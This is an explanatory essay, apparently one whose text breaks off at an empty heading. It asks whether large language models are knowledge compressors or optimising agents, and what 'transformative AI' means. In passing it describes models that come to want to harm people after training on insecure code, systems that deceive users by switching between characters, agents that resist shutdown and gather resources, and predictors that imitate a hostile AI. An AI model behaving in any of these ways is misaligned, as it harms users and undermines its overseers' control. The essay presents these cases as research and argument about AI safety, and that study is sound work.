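# Large language models as compressors and synthesisers of knowledge, and the case that they will transform society soon

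## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Nearly a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts.

Some writers argue that large language models (LLMs) will soon change society a great deal because of how they work. They hold that an LLM is a different sort of machine from the goal-maximising agent of older AI theory. In their view, training packs much of recorded human knowledge into one system, which can then recombine that knowledge across human languages, program code and formal notation. They infer an ability from a training method, then an economic forecast from that ability, and each inference needs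 its own support.

### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", it might assign 0.9 to "Paris" and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

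The network consists of layers of simple units, and every connection between units has a numerical strength, its weight. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism computes how much each part of the text should count when the network processes a given token. Training changes the weights so as to lower one score, the log-loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the right token a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, at 1/8 it scores 3 bits, and at 1/1,000 about 10. Over a text of N tokens, training minimises the average

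L = −(1/N) Σₜ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is token number t. Truth and usefulness do not enter into this score, except so far as they make text easier to predict.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes the training of a small model with a billion weights. The model trained on 50 billion tokens of text, mostly high-quality web data (60%) and mathematics (20%), with smaller shares from Wikipedia (7%), scientific papers (5%) and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2%). Each update to the weights used about two million tokens, so training took about 24,000 updates. Leading systems follow the same principle but cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

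The result is a base model, which continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with a small open model from the Ministral family. When given an instruction, the model keeps writing as though the instruction were the opening of a document. Developers therefore add post-training. They usually begin by training the model on example instructions and good answers, which is still prediction training. People then rank alternative answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more probable, while a constraint keeps the weights from drifting so far that the model loses its command of language. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the LLM on the comparisons themselves. Developers also use task rewards,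 which the model receives when its answer passes an automatic check by a verifier, such as a suite of software tests.

The distinction between a base model and a post-trained one has blurred, because a "base model" in 2026 may already have been trained on a good deal of material about how to carry out tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, lists "midtraining" between the main prediction run and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes training a base model on up to 500 billion more tokens, including software-engineering data and records of agents at work. The share of files the model could rebuild exactly in a test called LoCoDiff rose from zero to 26.8%.

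The *International AI Safety Report* also finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. "Trained to predict text" accurately describes how a current system's training began, but it leaves out much of what developers did next.

An LLM by itself only outputs tokens. To let it act, developers wrap it in a program that scans the output for commands in an agreed format, such as a request to search the web or run code, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input. The model and program repeat this loop many times and together form an AI agent, a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

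### The classical optimising agent

"Agent" has an older and stricter meaning. A classical optimising agent has one fixed objective, in the form of a utility function U that gives a number to every possible outcome. It also has beliefs, in the form of the probability P(s | a) that outcome s follows action a. It takes the action with the highest expected utility:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s)

For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

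Suppose a delivery system must choose between a motorway and a back road. The motorway offers a 90% chance of arriving early, worth 10, and a 10% chance of a traffic jam, worth −20, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The back road is slow but certain, worth 6, so the system takes the motorway. If the chance of a jam rises to 20%, the motorway's expected utility falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and the system switches to the back road, although its objective has not changed.

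A base model could be given the written log of a human dispatcher who faced this choice, cut off just before the decision. If dispatchers in such logs take the back road seven times in ten, the prediction with the lowest expected log-loss is 0.7 for the back road and 0.3 for the motorway, which averages about 0.88 bits. A model that put 0.99 on the motorway because it is the better route would average about 4.7 bits. Prediction training therefore favours matching what people wrote, including their mistakes, which is why some writers regard an LLM as a simulator of many possible speakers. Whether that description still fits a model after training on rewards is a separate question, as is whether an AI agent built on an LLM chooses by anything like the formula.

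Older theory centred on the optimising agent partly because reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward, seemed in the 2010s like the most likely route to powerful AI. Treating AI as an optimising agent also let theorists reason about machines nobody had built. They argued, for instance, that an agent with almost any goal would do better by gathering resources and avoiding being switched off.

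### Compression, synthesis and structured language

Knowledge compression means storing the regularities in a body of information in less space than the information itself takes up. The squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 take more than 5,500 digits to write out, but the rule "multiply each number by itself" fits on one line and reproduces every digit, so the compression is lossless. A JPEG file is lossy because it drops some of a photograph's detail. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes large models as lossy in the same sense and compares them with market prices. A price condenses a vast amount of detail about production and demand into one number. Buyers can use that number without knowing the detail, and nobody could reconstruct the detail from it.

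Simple arithmetic on the billion-weight model above shows why the loss is severe. Fifty billion tokens, at roughly four characters each, make about 200 gigabytes of text. A billion weights at two bytes apiece make 2 gigabytes. The network is far too small to hold its training text word for word, so most of what it keeps must take the form of patterns. (A model can also serve as part of a lossless compressor, since predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task; there the compressed file makes up for whatever the model gets wrong.)

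Knowledge synthesis means combining information from separate sources into a statement or result that none of them contains. For example, one paper might report that a drug lowers the level of a protein, and another that patients with a certain disease have too much of that protein. Suggesting that the drug might help those patients is synthesis, but summarising the two papers side by side is not. The suggestion may be wrong, and only a trial can settle that, so counting new combinations is a poor way to measure new knowledge.

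Structured language is any notation with exact rules, such as program code, database queries, or proofs that a computer can check. The question "Which customers ordered twice in March?" leaves open whether cancelled orders count, but a database query that answers it has only one interpretation. This exactness lets a machine run the query or check a proof, but the query may still not express what the person meant.

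### What "transformative" means

The term transformative AI goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this left much to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three alternative tests:

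- AI able to do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI able to do, at about the cost of human labour, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages;
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

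Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a less strict standard than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system might meet it through its work in a few important fields. His examples include software that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, which is close to what is now claimed for LLMs. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and said that the only defensible position was to be very uncertain.

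Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* reported that most people took "transformative" to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy meant, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was everywhere. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than during the Black Death or either world war. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House had all described AI as already transforming finance, the world or American life. They proposed distinguishing three kinds of change: a lasting change in one important domain, as nuclear weapons made in warfare; a broad change, like the one electricity brought; and a change on the scale of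 the industrial revolution.

Other writers have defined the term by a numerical threshold, but they choose different ones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) sets the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) list several, including 80% of human tasks and 30% annual growth in output. They also point out that counting tasks is a flawed measure, because machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800, and people moved on to other work. The same three economists later chose a productivity measure in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they count AI as transformative if it increases the growth of total-factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital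 combined, by at least three to five times the historical average. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, however, they say they asked contributors to imagine a capability, Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", and they leave the contributors to work out its effects.

Writers in 2026 still use "transformative" inconsistently. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), models three futures for the United States. In the mildest, AI makes output in 2030 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been. In the most extreme, output is 32% higher and the economy is growing at 15% a year. The title applies the word to all three, but only the most extreme comes near Karnofsky's meaning. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which uses the word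 in the strong sense. As printed in Fortune (2026), the statement says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Guggenheim, reporting on the statement in a newsletter, called AI "the transformative technology" in passing.

Karnofsky's broad definition is still the best standard for judging the argument about LLMs, because it specifies how large the change must be without assuming how it happens. No statistic directly measures change on this definition, so the productivity threshold is a useful supplement.

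### Three claims that can come apart

The argument consists of three claims. The difference claim is that LLMs differ in kind from classical optimising agents. The synthesis claim is that they compress knowledge and combine it across human and structured languages. The impact claim is that they will soon have a large effect on society.

A sceptic can accept only the difference claim. The predictor behind the next-word suggestions on an old phone keyboard had no goal, little knowledge and modest effects, and LLMs might be a much bigger version of the same thing.

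The synthesis claim does not depend on the difference claim. If heavy training on task rewards turned an LLM into something close to an optimising agent, the knowledge in its weights could remain, and the system might use it more effectively. Synthesis also does not guarantee a large impact on society. Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are intelligent agents and hold that they reorganise human knowledge at scale, but leave open whether the consequences will match those of print or markets. They cite Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption hold back innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited.

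The impact claim could be true even if the other two were false. Karnofsky wrote two years before the first GPT model, and nothing in his definition concerns language. AI that did routine office work cheaply enough could pass his wage test without producing any new ideas, and so could a classical optimising agent. An impact can also be large without being near. Societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, as Korinek remarked when the July statement appeared.

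Evidence for one claim therefore seldom supports another. The evidence relevant to the difference claim is conceptual argument about what each kind of training rewards, experiments on goal-directedness (how far a system uses the abilities it has to reach a given goal), and study of the network's internal workings. The synthesis claim draws on more kinds of evidence. Mathematics establishes the link between prediction and compression, and measurements show how well actual models compress. Controlled training experiments, in which researchers decide exactly which facts a model sees, can show what it stores and what it can combine. Studies of model internals test whether the same content in French and in Python has a shared representation, and task tests show whether a model's translation into code, or its work on an open scientific question, is correct.

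The direct evidence on the impact claim comes from workplace field trials and data on use, output and jobs. Task tests are less informative because results from tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evaluation gap. Forecasts are the only evidence about future years, and even careful ones are judgements. Good economic data may also not settle the claim for a while. Korinek and colleagues observe that the muted effects on employment so far fit both a future in which AI changes little and the first years of one in which it changes nearly everything. In their model, almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

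## Arguments about whether language models are optimising agents

The case for the difference claim begins with what prediction training rewards. *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published on the internet forum LessWrong in September 2022, argued that a network trained on text is not the same thing as the agent it produces. Safety theorists had mostly assumed that a trained network and its agent are the same. That assumption fairly describes a chess program that learned by reinforcement, where the network is the player and plays to win.

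### The simulator view

The argument has four steps:

1. Prediction training scores a network only on how well its probabilities match the next token of existing text.
2. That text records people with every sort of goal, most of whom pursue their goals imperfectly, and it also contains a great deal that pursues nothing, such as the year in a date stamp.
3. A network that scores well must be able to continue text by any of these people, and the prompt determines which of them appears.
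4. Any goals in the output therefore belong to the character and not to the network.

Janus called the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, and compared the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern students who pass an exam and students who fail it, so one student's failure does not show that the laws prevent others from passing. Similarly, a wrong answer to one prompt shows little about what the network could produce from another.

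*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to explain how a chatbot plays a character. A person playing the game chooses an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot chooses nothing in advance and generates each answer to be consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the program regenerate that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. The paper likewise describes the chatbot's character as a range of possible characters that the conversation gradually narrows. It adds that recording the object in a hidden note would solve this problem in the game. Many current models write out hidden working before they reply, so the demonstration suits older chatbots best.

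Janus also stated the separation between network and character as a general principle, the prediction orthogonality thesis. It holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's power. The name comes from the older orthogonality thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Janus added only the assumption that agents are predictable. A good predictor reproduces poor choices too, as with the dispatchers' logs, so better prediction need not mean better decisions.

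The thesis is weaker than it may sound because it covers only what a predictor can produce, not which character a given prompt will bring out. Janus also noted that it depends on training having produced a network that does nothing except predict.

### Why a predictor has no reason to control its prompt

Janus's argument about incentives is more exact. Write θ for the network's weights, D for the fixed collection of training text, P_θ for the texts the model would generate itself, and R for a reward. The two kinds of training then look like this:

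prediction: minimise the average of −log P_θ(x), with x drawn from D

reinforcement: maximise the average of R(x), with x drawn from P_θ

In prediction training, a network's weights affect its score but not the texts it is trained on, which come from a fixed distribution D. The network therefore cannot lower its log-loss by making documents easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the texts itself, so changing the weights also changes which situations it meets, and training favours weights that lead to rewarding ones.

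Janus gave the example of an image generator that learned to draw anime characters by trying to fool a second network that separated real drawings from forgeries. Hands are hard to draw, and because the generator controlled its own samples, it learned to pose its characters with their hands out of sight. A network that had to predict the rest of a given drawing could not have avoided drawing hands this way.

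The attention mechanism complicates this argument. It lets later predictions in a document use computations from earlier positions, so training also shapes those earlier computations to be useful later. But the main point still holds, because the document itself stays fixed.

The essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that anyone who uses GPT for long enough begins to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus replied that such an agent would be expected to steer conversations towards predictable text and resist interruption, and that training rewards neither. This is a good argument about incentives, but it cannot show what a network has learned.

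### Optimisation inside the predictor, and outside it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A hash function, for instance, turns a password into a scrambled string by a calculation that is quick to do but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page lists the scrambled string first and the password after it. The person who made the page only had to calculate the string from the password, but a perfect predictor would have to work out the password from the string, and simulating that person would not help.

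No real model will manage that. But the example shows that prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, and that a network under enough pressure might learn general methods of problem-solving. These could include an internal search for whatever best serves some objective, which theorists call an inner optimiser. The model would be an agent in the classical sense only if the search ranged over effects on the world as well as candidates for the next token. Prediction training neither rewards nor rules out that wider search. Other researchers have examined the published accounts of how a subroutine might take over an imitation learner and found each implausible.

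In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), another pseudonymous writer, Veedrac, accepted that the network may have no goals but argued that this does not make it safe, because its output can have the effects of an agent's actions even if the model does not care about the consequences. If someone asks a very capable model for the most effective way to achieve something, a good answer might be a short program that takes a step, checks the result and calls the model again to choose the next step. Running that program would create an agent, even though the model only answered a question.

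Veedrac's argument is compatible with all four steps of the simulator argument, but it removes most of the reassurance a reader might take from them. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no agency of its own, yet they reach a similar conclusion about danger. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, a fraud it commits harms the victim just as much even if it was only playing a part.

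### Choosing what to predict

If an LLM is a predictor, its users can try to choose what it predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues proposed prompts whose most likely continuation comes from careful humans rather than a hostile AI. They thought prediction was so simple that it should be easier to get a network to adopt it than any other objective they knew of.

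The plan can fail because a brilliant document may be more likely to come from a hostile AI than from a human. Imagine that a user wants a brilliant solution to an unsolved problem and writes a prompt that looks like the start of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's predictions imply that humans write 99% of such documents and a hostile AI writes 1%, and that one in 10,000 of the human documents is brilliant, compared with one in ten of the AI's. Brilliant human documents then make up about 0.01% of the total, and brilliant AI documents make up 0.1%. If the document is brilliant, there is about a 91% chance that the hostile AI wrote it, so a good predictor would usually continue the text as that AI would.

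Hubinger and colleagues concluded that asking more of a model generally means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. They still thought that conditioning on a good outcome could work much better than just hoping for one, provided the model assigned a low probability to a hostile superintelligence already existing. The simulator view is therefore less reassuring about requests for work that no human has done than about ordinary requests.

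### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell and colleagues draw on social science to argue that large models differ from intelligent agents. An agent, in their account, perceives and acts on a changing world, builds new models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. Large models rearrange what people have already produced, so they argue that these models belong with print, markets and bureaucracies, and that more data and computing power will not turn them into agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is, in their view, dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They argue that people mistake the chatbot for an agent because cultures have always passed on information through invented characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit.

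This account is useful for explaining where a model's knowledge comes from, but less useful for deciding whether a model optimises, because its test for agency is stricter than the one in AI theory. Farrell and his co-authors require an agent to design new objectives, which a classical optimising agent never does. A chess engine would fail their test even though it is very good at choosing moves that win.

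Their claim about scale also omits changes in training methods. They reasonably count human ratings as further evidence that models depend on people. But when a verifier assigns the reward, no person has to rate the answer, and the model may succeed with a method that nobody ever wrote down. An LLM could therefore come to behave more like an optimiser even if its sources still make it a cultural technology.

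### Designs that would keep agency out

Another group of arguments concerns what developers could build. Karnofsky proposed in 2012 that advanced AI might be a tool, like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. Eric Drexler similarly regards intelligence as a resource that people can focus, combine and apply to different purposes, and he thinks it is no longer useful to picture it as a creature.

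Drexler's *Large Knowledge Models* (2025) describes a system like this. In today's LLMs, knowledge is spread across billions of weights, so nobody can attach a source to a particular fact, and correcting one fact usually means more training, which may disturb others. Many products reduce these problems by having the LLM search for documents and read them before it answers, but the model has to interpret the same text again each time, and the interpretation is lost unless someone saves it.

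Drexler would put the knowledge in a separate store. A model would first translate documents into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning independently of any one language. The system would save each vector separately, with a record of its sources. Other processes would then compare the entries, filter out errors, and add inferences along with the reasoning behind them. When a user asked a question, an LLM would consult the store and put the answer into words. Developers could add, correct or delete an entry without retraining, and a reader could trace a conclusion to the documents that support it.

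| | Today's LLM | LLM that searches documents | Drexler's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge is | In the weights | In the weights and in outside text | Mostly in an outside store of vectors |
| Link to sources | None for facts in the weights | To the documents it retrieves | On every entry, including inferences |
| How to correct it | More training | Replace the document | Edit the entry |
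| What happens to new conclusions | Lost after the session | Lost unless someone saves them | Added to the store |

A store like this optimises nothing, so the difference claim would be true of the knowledge by construction. It would not be true of every system that used the knowledge, because anyone with access could connect an agent to the store. Drexler calls knowledge models tools rather than autonomous entities, but he expects better knowledge to speed up production, medicine and war.

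Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would apply the restriction to the reasoning system as well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, starts from the premise that models can pick up goals by imitating people or learning to please them. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that does neither and would explain the world without acting in it. One component forms theories that might explain a set of observations, and another answers questions by weighting each theory by its probability. If a theory with a probability of 70% implies a 1% risk of harm from some action, and a rival with a probability of 30% implies a 20% risk, the system should report a risk of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

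In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argued against keeping AI a tool, because agents should be both more profitable and more intelligent. He reasoned that a program that can only advise has to wait for a person at every step, so a trading firm that relies on one will lose to a firm whose program trades by itself. He also argued that a system will learn more from the same resources if it chooses which data to examine, which calculations to run and which experiments to try, instead of taking whatever it is given.

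Gwern's commercial argument has held up well, as developers now sell LLMs as AI agents. But he showed only that people have strong reasons to build agents, not that a predictor is one or must become one. His argument is most damaging to proposals that depend on everyone showing restraint. Bengio and his co-authors partly anticipate it, since they would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's next action and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

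### What post-training changes

Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to base models and conceded that reinforcement learning might start to break down the distinction between simulator and character. How far it does so depends partly on how hard the training pushes. When developers penalise departures from the original model, the best-scoring distribution has a known form:

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

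Here x is an answer, R(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose a base model gives a 90% chance to a sloppy answer with reward 0 and a 10% chance to a careful answer with reward 1. The careful answer's probability rises to about 23% when the penalty weight β is 1, and to 99.96% when β is 0.1. A strong penalty keeps the system close to the base model's predictions, adjusted as though by a new piece of evidence. As the penalty shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward, and the system starts to choose as a classical optimising agent would. Actual training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows that "predictor" and "optimiser" can be two ends of one scale.

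Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that current assistants retain much of the original predictor. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They say a base model learns to simulate a huge cast of characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In *persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, Anthropic says that users are talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". The researchers' main reason is that prediction training has already equipped the network to model people who pursue goals, and adapting that machinery is easier for the training process than building a new kind of agent from nothing.

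When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The theory explains this odd result, because a person who slips flaws into a client's code is more likely than most to be malicious. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the models do not develop this wish, presumably because a well-meaning person might also comply.

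Other results show that a post-trained model is no longer a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then ask a harmless question about dice if it lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. When asked only to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's message, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

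Marks and his co-authors do not think this settles where the preferences are, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, an idea that online writers illustrate with the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

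An intermediate possibility is that the network contains a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose that developers reward a model for knowledgeable answers but also for claiming not to know about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to switch from a character whose knowledge runs to 2025 to one whose knowledge stops in 2020, but only when those Olympics come up. The system as a whole would then deceive its users even though neither character was lying.

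The same researchers expect that much more post-training would make a different kind of agency more likely to develop. Networks that start from random weights have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess through reinforcement learning alone, with no human character to build on. But the researchers had not found their theory less useful over 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. In a reply to *the persona selection model*, a reader pointed out another possibility, which appears in the scenario *AI 2027*. Once developers spend more computation on reinforcement learning than on prediction, the extra training might distort the Assistant without replacing it.

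### Whether the difference will last

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AI designs modelled on the brain, accepts that today's LLMs differ from optimising agents but expects the difference to disappear. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that there are only two practical ways for an AI to find actions that achieve difficult things. It can search for actions that bring about the future it prefers, which he calls consequentialism and which is close to classical optimisation, or it can copy what skilled people do. He attributes the abilities of current LLMs almost entirely to copying, and considers them mostly harmless for that reason.

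In the earlier *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this copying a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A model that has learned to predict the next word can output that word. He argues that brains can't turn predictions directly into speech in this way, because predicting what someone will say involves hearing, while speaking requires commands to the throat muscles.

His prediction follows from a limit he sees in imitation. Humans invented language, science and industry without outside training data. Byrnes thinks present LLMs could not do something comparable, even if millions of them were sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He concludes that either LLMs will continue to depend on imitation and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will find a way to turn LLMs into full consequentialists. He thinks the first is more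 likely. In either case, the most capable systems would be optimising agents, and he expects them to be ruthless unless someone solves an open technical problem.

Byrnes's premise that nearly all of an LLM's ability comes from prediction training is disputable. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training. Marks and colleagues cite studies on both sides. One found that LLMs struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training data, and another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during later training. If post-training can create abilities on that scale, the change Byrnes expects may already have begun and may be gradual.

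A reader also objected that LLMs imitate people, and people invent, so a good enough imitation should invent too, perhaps with human scruples intact. Byrnes answered that an LLM can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but cannot reproduce the learning in between if the subject is missing from its training data. To keep learning, the models in the box would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argued that if they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up over the centuries, so they would have to test ideas by whether they achieve something.

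Drexler's knowledge store would also need a filter for what it keeps, and he proposes a different one, agreement among independent sources. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because the box is sealed, while Drexler's store would keep receiving documents from a world in which people run experiments and find out they were wrong.

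## Experiments on whether language models pursue goals

A classical optimising agent with the wrong goal does the same wrong thing every time, because the same action keeps scoring highest. A system with no steady goal should fail differently from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference. The title comes from an earlier essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, who suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and so are more of a "hot mess".

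### Splitting an error in two

The researchers gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually apply these terms to a model they retrain many times, but here the model stays fixed and the randomness comes from sampling tokens and, in some tests, from changing the example questions in the prompt. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error is scatter around a correct average.

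Suppose two models attempt a programming task with two tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Model A always passes the first test and fails the second. Model B passes each test in half of its runs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on test 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Pass rate on test 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias² | (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5 | (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25 |
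| Variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.5 |

The two models fail equally often, but only A fails the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks with this formula. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a similar split of the log-loss, and other error measures gave similar results.

On a single test with pass rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. This ratio adds information to the pass rate only when there are several tests or questions, because it then also depends on whether the failures are concentrated on the same ones.

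### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, whose largest model here had 32 billion weights. All date from 2025, and all can write out their reasoning before they answer. They worked on three kinds of task, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
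- 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, where the model edits code and software tests check the result;
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

Across all tasks and models, errors became more incoherent as the reasoning or the sequence of actions grew longer. In one example, which the researchers chose because its variance was among the highest in the set, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

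Models also reason longer on harder questions, so an apparent effect of length might really be an effect of difficulty. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. Splitting the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave the same result.

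This control removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't establish that longer thinking causes the scatter. A long argument may make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one does. That effect would come from the questions, and any model might show it. Starting down a confusing path by chance might also lead a model both to write more and to give an unusual answer.

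When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much reasoning a model may do, error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning therefore does not always make errors less consistent. The researchers suspect that a bigger budget gives a model more room to go back and correct its mistakes.

Averaging several answers helped more. In a test with o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E, as theory predicts, and did not change the bias. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

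### Mixed results on size

Hägele and colleagues also asked whether bigger models make more consistent errors. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on the easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern. The errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions.

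The first version of the abstract stressed that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) called this selective, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He pointed out that for Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. His reading of the model tests seems fair. They give little reason to expect that size alone will make errors consistent, but they don't show a general trend towards incoherence.

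The paper also reports a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. On the whole, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters, and it concerns impressions. A commenter on RobertM's post also noticed that the instructions conflated having one well-defined goal with not undermining oneself. A person with many unrelated interests might have no single goal and still not undermine themselves.

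### Training a small network to imitate an optimiser

To test the idea under controlled conditions, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an optimiser. They wrote an ordinary program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by stepping downhill. The function has four variables and curves 50 times more sharply in some directions than in others. The program produced 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each. Transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights then learned, through next-token prediction, to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written as strings of digits.

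Hägele and colleagues then had each transformer generate 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, so that its mistakes carried over into later steps. Larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the transformers learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps.

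RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, and that nothing in the experiment resembled a system that wanted something else. The design supports his objection, because every walk in the training data led to the same point, so no network had a rival goal to learn. The transformers also always chose their most probable token, so the variance came from the different starting points, whereas in the tests of large models it came from repeated attempts at one question. The experiment does show that a predictor can learn to optimise, and that it does so imperfectly, but it is much less informative about which goals a large model will end up with.

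### Language models as dynamical systems

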